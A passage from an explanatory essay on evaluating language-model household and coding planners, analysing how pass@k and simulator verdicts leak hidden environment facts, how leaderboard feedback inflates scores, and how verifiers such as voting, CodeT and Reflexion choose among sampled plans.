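With plain sampling, only 7.79 per cent of the plans from the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) were executable, although people judged 77.86 per cent of them correct. The full method raised executability to 73.05 per cent but lowered correctness to 66.13 per cent. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, executability rose from 18.07 to 78.57 per cent. Both models still had only one graded attempt per task, so the gains in executability did not come from extra attempts.

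Translating a plan into permitted actions predictably makes it less correct, because the closest permitted action may not be what the plan needed. In Gramopadhye and Szafir's experiments, larger models often wrote elaborate steps that had no good match, and the translated plans drifted from the task.

### What a verdict would have given away

Suppose the researchers had instead run all ten plans for a task and kept one that the simulator accepted. The choice would have depended on whether the home had a mop, whether a particular door started open, whether the character was already sitting down, and which actions the simulator supported. The model had none of these details about the home when it wrote the plans, but someone who saw only the chosen plan might think it did.

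This matters because Huang and colleagues wanted to measure what the model had learned from text. If the simulator helps to pick the plan, the score also reflects information from the simulator. A company that only wanted a working plan for one home might not care where the information came from.

Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, ran the same method on 100 tasks in seven scenes and recorded what went wrong. Of the 700 combinations, 192 ended in an error. In 51 per cent of the errors, the character was not holding an object it needed, and in about 11 per cent it was sitting when it had to stand. They noticed that the planner tended to assume objects were readily available. It also failed at "Keep cats inside while door is open" because the door was closed at the start.

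Some of these failures reveal facts about a particular home, but others don't. A plan that pours milk without first picking it up will fail in every kitchen, and a careful reader could find the mistake without running the plan. The simulator's feedback therefore mixes privileged information about the home with errors that are visible in the plan itself. The argument for allowing only one attempt is stronger for failures that depend on the home, such as the cat's door, than for mistakes like the one with the milk.

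Raman and colleagues also tested how useful it was for the planner to find out that a step had failed. The simulator stopped at the failed step so that the system could try something else and continue in the same episode. The table shows three versions, all in VirtualHome. Correctness raters saw each plan only up to the point where it could no longer run, so these ratings aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

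| What happened after a failed step | Executable plans (%) | Judged correct (%) | Retries or corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan stopped | 72.52 | 38.15 | none |
| The system tried its other candidates for that step | 76.43 | 38.89 | 7.67 |
| The model read "Task Failed" and wrote a new step | 97.57 | 41.11 | 1.08 |

Telling the model only "Task Failed" raised executability by 25 points. Adding the cause of the failure brought it to 98.29 per cent, which was hardly any higher. VirtualHome has 22 types of precondition error, such as a character having no free hand or an object being inside something closed, but the model could usually guess what to do without being told which error had occurred.

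Trying the other candidates helped much less. But the experiment doesn't show how much Huang and colleagues would have gained by running all ten of their plans, so it may not count against the single-attempt rule, which was meant to stop repeated trying. If the fridge is shut, ten ways of taking out the milk will all fail. Ten complete plans might differ more, and one of them might open the fridge.

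Repeated trying worked better for a real robot with fewer options. Raman and colleagues gave a four-legged robot with one arm six tasks in each of two rooms. The robot had 14 types of skill, and each room had about nine objects. Trying other candidates raised executability from 41.64 to 75.00 per cent, the same level it reached with the "Task Failed" message. The share of plans judged correct fell from 16.67 to 13.33 per cent. The exact figures mean little with only 12 combinations of task and room, but it makes sense that blind search works better when there are fewer things to try.

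Gramopadhye and Szafir provide more direct evidence that facts about the scene help a planner. They gave their planner a list of the objects in the home and their locations. It matched each step to an object that was present, favoured objects near the character, and chose its worked example partly by how similar the example's home was to the current one. Using a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3, they raised the share of steps that ran before a failure from 16.4 to 50.8 per cent. The changes to the scoring also made the plans longer and discouraged repetition, so knowing the scene can't account for the whole gain. Still, the planner used the same sort of facts that another planner could learn from failed attempts.

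How much a failure reveals also depends on how the evaluator prepares the home. In the original VirtualHome, before running a program, Puig and colleagues added any objects it mentioned that were missing from the scene. Under that procedure, a failure can't reveal that the home had no mop, because a missing mop would have been added, but it can still reveal that a precondition does not hold.

Choosing plans by executability could also have favoured short plans that accomplish very little. Puig and colleagues point out that an empty program is always executable in their simulator and that shorter programs are more likely to run. People rating the plans might notice this problem afterwards, but the executability score would not show it.

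### Did the study follow its own rule?

Before its one graded attempt, the planner benefited from the simulator through the choice of settings and the list of permitted actions. Huang and colleagues do not present either as a breach of their rule, and the criticism that follows is not theirs.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as the temperature and the threshold for ending a plan, rather than values the model learns in training. In the notes to their code, Huang and colleagues warn that language models are highly sensitive to these settings and may need different ones for the best results. For the paper, they compared runs with different settings and ranked them by executability and similarity to human plans. Measuring executability requires running the plans in the simulator, and measuring similarity requires comparing them with the human answers.

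The study doesn't mention a separate set of tasks for this search. If the researchers used the 88 test tasks, the simulator had already graded several plans for each task before they chose which run to report. The final system would still submit one plan per task, but earlier grades on the same tasks would have influenced the choice of system.

This would leak information in the way their rule forbids, but much less of it. Suppose they compared nine settings. Each setting applies to every task, so they could choose among only nine complete sets of 88 plans. Picking the best of ten plans separately for each task would have let them assemble any of 10⁸⁸ sets. A single temperature, such as 0.3, can't carry details about individual tasks, such as that the mug is in drawer 4 or that the cat's door is shut.

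Choosing the best run can still inflate a score by luck. With 88 tasks and a true executability of about 73 per cent, a typical chance error is nearly five percentage points, if each task counts as one independent trial. If nine settings were equally good and their errors unrelated, the highest score would be about seven points too high on average. In practice, the inflation would be smaller because the errors would be related: every setting faces the same tasks, so an easy set helps them all.

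Raman and colleagues tried nine combinations of temperature and repetition penalty, using the version of the system that retries other candidates. Executability ranged only from 74.15 to 77.15 per cent, and the combination they chose scored about one point above the average of the nine. This gives an idea of how much smaller the effect of choosing settings is. The chosen combination's results on all five measures are identical to the test results they report for that version, which suggests that they also chose settings on their test tasks.

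An effect of that size can't explain gains of 60 points or more. But it could explain part of the 5.5-point difference in executability between Codex and GPT-3 with the full method, so that difference is weak evidence that one model was better. The human ratings of correctness are less affected by the problem because the researchers did not use them to rank the runs.

Preventing this kind of leak does not take many tasks. Gramopadhye and Szafir divided 285 tasks from the same collection into 160 for examples, 25 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. Huang and colleagues could have set aside 25 of their 204 examples for choosing settings. They would still have used the simulator to make those choices, but without grading plans for any test task. A stricter evaluation would also use different homes for choosing settings and for testing, because separate tasks can still take place in the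 same kitchen.

Learning from the simulator before the test is otherwise ordinary training. Puig and colleagues did this openly when they trained a model to turn written descriptions into programs. They rewarded the model for similarity to the human program and added a small bonus if the simulator could run the result. On a set of simpler, artificially generated programs, the bonus raised executability from 35.5 to 39.8 per cent. They used the simulator's feedback to improve the model before the test, not to choose its answer to a test question.

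The list of 47,522 permitted actions probably helped the planner far more than the choice of settings did. Huang and colleagues took the actions from the VirtualHome simulator, so the translator could replace an unsupported phrase with a supported one. This removed one of the two reasons for rejecting a plan. Some of the rise from 7.79 to 73.05 per cent therefore comes from giving the planner the simulator's vocabulary, rather than from knowledge already in GPT-3.

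Still, the list isn't privileged information if the agent would have it whenever it had to act. The makers of a robot know which skills they have given it, and the robot can take a list of them into any home. Raman and colleagues make the same assumption about their own robot. The list is also the same for every task and scene. It may include "open drawer", but it doesn't show which drawer the mug is in, or whether the home has a drawer. It would leak information about the test home if someone shortened it to the actions that work there, because the planner could then infer from "grab mop" that the home had a mop.

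## How much does a failed attempt reveal, and is the leakage argument sound?

A planner that has read a list of permitted actions still doesn't know where the mug is. After a plan to get it from drawer 1 fails, the planner, or whoever is choosing among its plans, knows slightly more. Huang and colleagues argued that repeated trial and error amounts to probing the environment for privileged information. The strength of that argument depends on how much each failure reveals.

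Suppose the room has ten identical drawers and the mug is equally likely to be in any of them. The planner cannot look inside them before committing to a plan. The simulator stops a plan at its first failed step, so each plan can try only one drawer.

### The best possible score without looking

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe how to make decisions when an agent cannot see the true state of the world. The agent keeps a belief, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in. In the mug room, the belief gives each drawer 10 per cent. To value a plan, the agent works out how well it would do in each state and weights the results by the belief. If success is all that counts, the value of plan *a* is

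$$V_a(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,p(a,s)$$

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* under belief *b*, and *p*(*a*, *s*) is the chance that plan *a* succeeds if *s* is the true state. *V*\* is the highest value of any single open-loop plan. In the mug room, every plan works for one drawer out of ten, so *V*\* is 10 per cent.

An open-loop agent with this belief and one attempt cannot beat *V*\* on average. It may draw a thousand samples, take a vote among them or pick one at random. Whatever the method, it ends up choosing each plan *a* with some probability π(*a*), and that probability can't depend on the true state because the agent doesn't know it. Its chance of success is therefore a weighted average of the plans' values, and no average can exceed the largest number in it:

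$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,V_a(b)\;\le\;V^*$$

So if a system's pass@k is higher than *V*\*, no open-loop agent with the same information could match that score in a single attempt, and the difference must have come from the verdicts.

In the mug room, a planner that has to commit to one drawer succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Ten random guesses that may repeat a drawer include the right one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An agent that remembers its failures never opens the same drawer twice, so it always finds the mug within ten guesses.

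The bound applies to averages over many rooms, and it assumes that the belief matches how often mugs are in each drawer. In any one room, a plan for drawer 4 either works or doesn't, so a lucky planner can score above *V*\* on a short test.

*V*\* also depends on what happens after a failed step. In ALFWorld, the text-based household, an impossible command returns "Nothing happens" and the episode continues. One long plan could therefore open all ten drawers in turn and try to take the mug from each. That plan would always work, so *V*\* would be 100 per cent and no number of graded attempts could beat it. The argument for a single attempt is much weaker in an environment where a failed step doesn't end the episode.

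A closed-loop agent can also beat *V*\* without any leak, because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The same proof covers this case if we replace the fixed plan with a policy, meaning a rule for making those choices. The limit is then the value of the best policy for one episode.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a score called PASS@(k,T), which separates the number of attempts, *k*, from the maximum rounds of interaction in each attempt, *T*. At *T* = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. The paper treats any gain from a larger *T* as one that resampling cannot achieve. That may well be true for questions with countless possible answers, but it is false in the mug room. Guessing without looking, with an oracle to grade each guess, has a 65 per cent chance of success within ten tries and over 99.9 per cent within 100.

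### How much information a verdict carries

When drawer 1 is empty, the probability for each of the other drawers rises from 10 to 11.1 per cent. Kaelbling and colleagues update beliefs this way after every observation. In one of their examples, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, and the third square is its goal. At the start, the probability that it is on the goal is zero, and the other three squares are equally likely. It tries to move east, which works nine times out of ten, and still doesn't detect the goal. The probability that it is on the first square is now 10 per cent, and the second and fourth squares have 45 per cent each.

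Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Locating the mug among ten drawers takes log₂10, or 3.32 bits. The first failure provides only 0.15 bits because it rules out one drawer in ten. The ninth provides a whole bit because it rules out one of the last two drawers, so the agent then knows where the mug is even though every attempt has failed.

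In any environment, the number of attempts also limits how much information the verdicts can carry. If the attempts stop at the first success, the record of up to *k* verdicts has only *k* + 1 possible forms, because the success came on one of the *k* attempts or never came. The record therefore carries at most log₂(*k* + 1) bits, which is 3.46 bits for ten attempts and just under 10 bits for a thousand. If the evaluator continues after a success and reports every verdict, the record has 2^*k* possible forms and can carry up to *k* bits.

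In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) count possible records in the same way to bound how much feedback can distort a result. The same argument applies to plans. For each of the *k* + 1 possible records, the agent has a plan it would choose next. Each of those plans succeeds with probability at most *V*\*, so the chance that any of them would work is at most (*k* + 1)*V*\*. The plan the agent chooses after *k* verdicts is one of them, so its chance of success has the same bound.

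The mug room reaches this limit exactly. After trying three different drawers, the agent has found the mug in 30 per cent of rooms and can repeat the plan that worked. In the other 70 per cent, it has a one-in-seven chance of picking the right drawer next, which adds 10 percentage points. Its next plan therefore succeeds 40 per cent of the time, four times *V*\*. A few failures reveal much only when there were few possibilities to begin with. If the mug were equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, ten verdicts could raise the chance of success from 0.1 to only 1.1 per cent.

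A failed attempt can be as informative as a look. Meuleau and Smith (2012), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, studied planning for a Mars rover, where plans had to be simple enough for people to check. They started with the best fixed sequence of actions, whose value is *V*\* in the notation used here, and calculated how much the plan improves if it may contain up to *k* points at which the rover observes something and chooses a branch. In the mug room, a plan with one such point can look in drawer 1, take the mug if it is there and otherwise go to drawer 2. This plan succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With *k* looks, the success rate is (*k* + 1) × 10 per cent, the same as after *k* verdicts.

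Picking one of nine settings for a whole test of 88 tasks uses at most log₂9, or 3.2 bits, while picking the best of ten plans separately for each task can use about 304 bits.

Bits measure how much an agent learns, but not how useful the knowledge is. For that, Kaelbling and colleagues refer to the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do once it knows more. Gathering information makes sense only if this improvement outweighs the resources spent getting it. Knowing the right drawer raises the chance of success from 10 to 100 per cent, so its value is 90 percentage points. A robot in a real room would have to spend time opening drawers to find the right one, whereas pass@k provides the same information without counting that time.

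In their best-known example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100, so opening one at random loses 45 points on average. The agent can also listen, which loses one point and identifies the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If it can go on indefinitely, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Suppose an evaluator made two copies of this situation with the tiger in the same place, had the agent open a different door in each and kept the better result. The score would be 10, with no points deducted for listening or for meeting the tiger.

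### Failures that the planner could have foreseen

Some failures reveal nothing about the home, such as trying to take milk from a fridge that is still shut. Suppose a model opens the fridge first in 40 per cent of its plans. One sampled plan then succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time.

This gain of 59 points doesn't require any knowledge of the home. *V*\* is close to 100 per cent because a plan that opens the fridge first works in nearly every kitchen. Grading all ten plans only made up for the model's own mistake. A pass@k above *V*\* therefore proves a leak, but one that is only above pass@1 does not.

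Most household tasks mix the two kinds of failure. Suppose the model picks one of the ten drawers at random and, in half of its plans, leaves out the step of opening it. A single plan then works 5 per cent of the time. The table compares methods of choosing one plan from ten that the model writes.

| Who or what chooses from the ten plans | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 |
| A verifier that reads the plans and rejects those that don't open the drawer | 10.0 |
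| The simulator's verdict | 40.1 |

The verifier has the same information as the planner, so its 5-point gain comes from catching mistakes. The remaining 30 points come from learning where the mug is. An evaluator could run this comparison on any benchmark by giving the same samples to an oracle and to a verifier that knows only what the agent knows. Because the samples are fixed, any difference between the two scores comes only from which sample each one chooses. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) uses a fixed pool of candidates in this way to test when using an available signal to choose among varied candidates gives a net gain.

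A real verifier also makes mistakes, which widen the gap between it and the oracle. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines this gap as pass@k minus the success rate of the samples the verifier selects, and treats it as a shortfall in verification that better methods should close. Likewise, *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) concludes that its agents' remaining room for improvement lies in the selector, not in generation. But when some facts are hidden, part of the gap may be impossible to close. In the mug room, even a verifier that read plans perfectly would score 30 points below the oracle.

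Repeating the test with nothing hidden can separate the verifier's mistakes from the leak. If both the planner and the verifier know which drawer holds the mug, any remaining gap must come from poor verification. Three of the four environments in *WATERFALL* (2026), a study of automated reward design, suit this check because they come in two versions, one where the relevant facts are visible from the start and one where they can be found only through exploration. The fourth has a button behind a solid cover and no fully visible version. No real camera or touch sensor could detect the button through the cover, so a method that relied on its position would work in simulation and fail on a real robot.

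An evaluator with several homes can also estimate the leak without a verifier. Huang and colleagues averaged their executability scores over seven scenes, which their planner could not see. Suppose one of its plans for a task runs in four scenes and another runs only in the other three. The better plan scores 4/7, or 57 per cent. If the simulator may pick a different plan for each scene, the score is 100 per cent. The extra 43 percentage points come entirely from knowing which home the agent is in. The 57 per cent may itself be slightly too high, because picking the better plan also used the verdicts. A careful evaluator would pick the plan on some homes and score it on others.

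Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, made a similar comparison with a model that controls a simulated robot from camera images. They saved the simulation at 263 points and drew eight candidate action sequences at each. They ran the first 16 steps of every candidate from its saved point, then let a fixed policy finish the episode. The robot succeeded 1.66 percentage points less often when candidates were chosen by the model's own value estimates than when they were chosen at random. Choosing with an oracle, which had access to the outcomes, improved on random choice by 1.40 points. Even that gain is uncertain, since the interval ran from −0.25 to 3.40 after allowing for differences between whole episodes.

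In 82 per cent of the saved states, the oracle's choice made no difference because every candidate led to the same outcome. The robot also took new images and replanned every 16 steps, which probably let it recover from a poor start. The result is therefore weak evidence about a planner that commits to a whole plan without further observations, but it does show that an oracle sometimes helps little.

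Liu and colleagues also ran every candidate twice, and their results show how easily an oracle's advantage can be overstated. When they chose the best candidate and scored it on the same runs, the gain appeared to be 7.1 points. It was 1.40 points with cross-fitting, which uses separate runs for choosing and scoring.

### Objections to the argument

Pass@k leaks information through selection, even though its samples are independent and no plan depends on an earlier verdict. If a person writes ten plans, one for each drawer, before running any of them, none of the plans contains any information about the room. But once the simulator has run all ten and someone has thrown away the nine that failed, the remaining plan reveals the right drawer.

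Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider an analyst who calculates several estimates from the same data and then decides which one to report. Write φ for the estimates, μ for their true values and *T* for the analyst's choice. If random error in each estimate has a typical size of σ (and very large errors are rare enough), the average bias of the reported estimate satisfies

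$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

*I*(*T*; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, in nats (about 1.44 bits each). It shows how strongly the choice depends on the results. If the analyst decides what to report before seeing the results, both the mutual information and the bias are zero. The same is true of keeping the plan with the highest average log probability, because that choice doesn't use the verdicts, whereas keeping the plan that worked depends on them completely.

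The formula puts the bias at no more than about ten points for the household planner's nine settings, where the typical chance error is nearly five points. The estimate in the previous section was seven points. For ten verdicts on a single task, the formula's limit is above 100 per cent, which makes it useless. Counting the possible records gives a better answer there.

The bias shows up if we move the mug to a random drawer and rerun the selected mug plan, which then succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the mug always stays in drawer 4, the plan keeps working, but its 100 per cent success rate doesn't show how well the planner would do in another room.

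The leakage argument does not imply that software developers cheat when they choose programs by testing them, because a clear specification leaves very little hidden state to leak. A program that meets the specification passes the tests whoever runs them, so *V*\* is close to 100 per cent. Choosing by the tests therefore mostly corrects the model's mistakes, as in the fridge example.

Vague specifications are different because the tests can reveal what the person wanted. Suppose a task asks for a list of scores to be sorted but doesn't say in which direction, and both are equally likely. *V*\* is then 50 per cent, but a model that writes one program for each direction has a pass@2 of 100 per cent. A developer who wrote the tests already knew which direction was wanted and can fairly use them to choose between the programs. A user without tests would receive one program, with an even chance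 that it is the wrong one. The mug planner is in the same position as this user because it has no verdict when it must act.

The word "equivalent" in Huang and colleagues' argument is harder to defend. It is accurate for the room of ten drawers, where *k* failed attempts reveal exactly as much as *k* looks, but wrong for the kitchen with the shut fridge, where the verdicts reveal nothing about the home that the planner needed to know. Even when verdicts do reveal hidden facts, they do so slowly. With a printout of every object's position, the planner could answer all questions about the home at once, whereas ten attempts that stop at the first success provide at most 3.46 bits of information.

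VirtualHome lies somewhere between these cases because it produces both kinds of failure, and nobody has measured *V*\* there. A more accurate version of the leakage argument is that repeated trial and error reveals hidden facts to the extent that the verdicts depend on them. This version still supports allowing only one attempt in a study of what a model knows from text, as long as nobody can distinguish repairs from leaks.

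### The same problem on leaderboards

Organisers of machine-learning contests have dealt with a similar leak for years. In a typical contest on the website Kaggle, teams predict labels for a set of examples, such as whether people will like each of several thousand photographs. They can submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows how each submission scored on some of the examples. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the data used for scoring, so the next score is no longer a fair estimate of how the model would do on new data.

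In the extreme case, a contestant can climb the leaderboard without looking at the examples at all. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe the method for labels that are either 0 or 1:

1. Submit many lists of random labels and note the scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
3. For each example, take the label that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

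With 4,000 labels on the public leaderboard, a random list gets about 2,000 right, typically give or take 32. The lists that survive the second step are right about 50.6 per cent of the time on average. Nobody can tell which of their labels are right, but for any given label, slightly more than half of the lists are likely to be correct. A majority vote across many of these lists is therefore more accurate than a typical single list.

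After *k* random submissions scored on *n* labels, the combined list beats 50 per cent by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). With 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, it gets about 57 per cent right. Using the same scores to pick the best of the 400 random lists would give only about 52 per cent.

Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The public score improved steadily with more submissions, but on the other 8,000 labels the combined list was no more accurate than random guessing.

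More ordinary habits can have the same effect. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples set aside for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no predictor's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The analyst kept attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest relationship in the training set. This predictor scored over 63 per cent on the holdout examples because the analyst had already used them to pick the attributes.

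The remedies limit how much each score reveals. Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This hides small random differences between submissions, so the attack has very little to combine. The whole history of feedback fits into a short record, for the same reason that verdicts carry few bits when the attempts stop at the first success. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows with the square root of that number.

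Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which compares the analyst's result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy.

Neither remedy suits a single household task. Noise can protect an average over thousands of labels because no one label affects it much. But adding enough noise to a verdict on one mug plan to hide what it reveals about the drawer would make the verdict useless as a score. How much the results reveal therefore depends on how they are grouped. If a team submits plans for 88 tasks and sees only how many succeeded, that number carries at most log₂89, or about 6.5 bits, whereas a separate verdict for every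 task can carry up to 88 bits in total.

The practical damage from leaderboards is less clear. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions from a real 200-team Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little sign of overfitting. The leading submissions generally did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones. Most contestants use the scores to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last, which is roughly what the Ladder would have allowed. A possible leak is a reason for caution about a score, but it doesn't prove that the score is inflated.

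The safest way to decide the final ranking is to use examples that have never produced feedback, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends. The EmbodiedBench (2026) challenge did this for agents that do simulated household and navigation tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives EmbodiedBench as an example of an environment that hides its full state, so agents must rely on what they see from their own position and on what has happened so far.

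In the first stage, from 15 April to 25 May, teams could submit results for scoring up to five times a day and 50 times in total. They ran the tasks on their own computers and uploaded records of the episodes, so the cap didn't limit how many times they could try a task. The challenge page describes the leaderboard as visible only to the host but also advertises a live one, so it is unclear how much teams could learn from it.

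The second stage closed both routes. The five best teams could each submit one working system, and the organisers ran it themselves on tasks they planned to release only after the contest. A team could still use any general skill it had developed in the first stage, such as a better way of searching a room, but remembering which drawer had held the mug would no longer help.

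## How can a system choose among plans without trying them?

Under a single-attempt rule, a household planner may write a hundred plans for fetching the mug, as long as a verifier picks one before the simulator runs any of them. The verifier might choose the most common plan, check each plan against written rules, or predict what each plan would do. Any of these methods is fair if it uses only facts the planner would have when it must act. But verifiers make mistakes, and sampling more plans doesn't remove those mistakes.

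### What a filter can achieve

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's plans work. A verifier passes 90 per cent of the plans that work and 10 per cent of those that don't, and the system carries out the first plan that passes. Out of every 100 plans, the verifier passes 18 of the 20 that work and 8 of the 80 that don't. Of the 26 plans that pass, 18 work, so the chosen plan succeeds 69 per cent of the time.

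In general, let *p* be the share of samples that are correct, *t* the chance that the verifier passes a correct sample (the true-positive rate), and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one (the false-positive rate). A sample is correct and passes with probability *pt*, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The accuracy of the samples that pass is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

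The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula, so the result is 69 per cent however many plans the model writes. A larger number only makes it likelier that some plan passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the overall chance of success with at most *N* samples, counting it as a failure if none passes:

$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f$$

With the same numbers, the chance of success is 18 per cent for one sample, 54 for five, 66 for ten and 69 for 20. Pass@20 for this model would be 99 per cent.

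With only one sample, the filter lowers the success rate, because it rejects a tenth of the working plans and there is no other plan to submit instead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a larger loss on a benchmark of real software repairs, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. A system can avoid this loss by submitting its only sample even when the verifier rejects it.

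The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A filter multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by *t*/*f*. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the filter multiplies them by nine, which gives 9 to 4. Reaching 95 per cent accuracy would require *t*/*f* to be 76. If *t* stayed at 90 per cent, the verifier would have to pass no more than about 1.2 per cent of the bad plans.

Filtering doesn't help when *t* and *f* are equal, as they are when plans differ only in where they assume the mug is. In the earlier room with ten drawers, half of the plans didn't include opening the drawer, and 5 per cent of all plans worked. A verifier that rejects every plan with the missing step has a *t* of 100 per cent. Its *f* is still 47 per cent, because 45 of every 95 failing plans are well formed but go to the wrong drawer. The formula gives 10 per cent, as before.

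### Why more samples can make things worse

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose the same verifier checks plans for two equally large groups of tasks, with success rates of 60 and 2 per cent per sample. A plan that passes will work 93 per cent of the time on an easy task but only 16 per cent on a hard one. With one sample per task, most passing plans are for easy tasks, and 80 per cent of all passing plans work. If the system keeps sampling until a plan passes, every hard task also ends with a passing plan, usually a wrong one, and only 54 per cent of passing plans work. If a wrong plan does as much harm as a working plan does good, the best limit in this example is three samples per task.

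Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to determine which programs were correct. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where false passes were more likely. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, submitting nothing was best.

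They also found that some weaker models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they were allowed, because their programs that passed the original tests were still right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. In the earlier example, where filtering could reach at most 69 per cent, any model that is right 75 per cent of the time on its first try would do better.

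Another result seems to contradict this one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured *f*, the rate at which wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests. It rose from 1.5 per cent for a small model, Vicuna-7B, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. But a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. If every correct program passes, about 3 per cent of the passing programs will be wrong for a model with a *p* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.31, compared with about 12 per cent for a model with a *p* of 0.1 and an *f* of 0.015.

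### Agreement among samples

The simplest verifier takes a vote and submits the most common answer. It uses only the samples, so it can't leak anything about the environment. Voting works when the right answers match and the wrong ones differ from each other. A model that is right only 30 per cent of the time will usually win the vote if its wrong answers are all different. If 40 per cent of its samples share one mistake, it will usually lose, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to lose. In the mug example, six of the ten plans go to drawer 1, so the vote picks drawer 1. Ranking by log probability probably would too.

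Voting also requires a way to tell when two samples agree. This is easy for numbers but harder for programs, because two programs can do the same thing with different code. AlphaCode ran its programs on the same inputs and compared what they did. *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compares a strict version of this method, where two programs agree only if all their results match, with a softer one that measures the share of matching results. Under the strict rule, one odd input is enough to make two nearly identical programs count as different. The paper proves that the soft measure is less affected by chance, and in experiments with three models and three sets of problems, the soft measure consistently chose better programs.

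The soft measure would probably suit household plans better too. Even people write widely different plans for the same chore, so a vote over complete plans would rarely include two that match.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

CodeT, a 2022 method, has a model write both programs and tests. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Menet and colleagues describe a group's score as its share of all the programs multiplied by the share of tests it passes.

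CodeT groups programs that pass the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying its share of the programs by the share of tests it passes. Suppose a model writes ten programs and ten tests. Six programs pass the same four tests and score 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Three pass the same nine tests and score 0.27. One passes all ten tests but scores only 0.10 because it is alone in its group. CodeT submits a program from the group of three. Using both shares makes it less likely to choose the lone program, which bad tests could favour, or one of the six, which could all contain the same mistake.

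CodeT uses the task description and a place to run code, which a programming agent would normally have. But tests the model writes itself contain no more information about what the user wants than the description does. In the earlier sorting example, the model would have to guess the sort direction for its tests as well. Menet and colleagues prove more generally that when a model revises its code after seeing test results, an ambiguous description leaves some error that no amount of feedback from running the code can remove.

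*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used tests written by the model itself to decide when a program was ready to submit. GPT-4 wrote a program and up to six tests. If the program failed any of them, the model wrote a short explanation of what went wrong and then a new version. Once a version passed, the system submitted it. The researchers ran the benchmark's own tests only on the submitted version, so they could report the result as pass@1.

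On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 80 to 91 per cent. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it fell from 80 to 77 per cent. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4 per cent were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3 per cent on MBPP. (These figures are one minus the result of the accuracy formula. They aren't values of *f*, which is the share of wrong programs that pass.)

Shinn and colleagues blame false passes for the poor result on MBPP, but false passes alone can only limit the gain, not push the score below the baseline. If a wrong first draft passes, the system submits the same wrong program that GPT-4 would have submitted without tests. To lose three points, the system must have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones, unless its first drafts were worse than the baseline's. Their data fit this explanation. On MBPP, 59 per cent of the programs that failed the self-written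 tests were correct, compared with 40 per cent on HumanEval. In those cases the test was wrong, and the model was likely to rewrite code that already worked.

A smaller experiment tested the method's two parts, tests and written explanations, separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 per cent, and the full method solved 68 per cent. With tests but no explanations, the score stayed at 60 per cent. With explanations but no tests, it fell to 52 per cent, because the model had no way to detect that a program was already correct and kept changing it. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, scored 26 per cent on HumanEval with or without the full method.

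### Judges and learned scorers

When answers can't be run, a system can ask a language model whether each one is right, or train a separate model to score them. Either kind of verifier uses the task, the answer and whatever it learned in training. This is fair if the training data didn't include the test tasks or their results.

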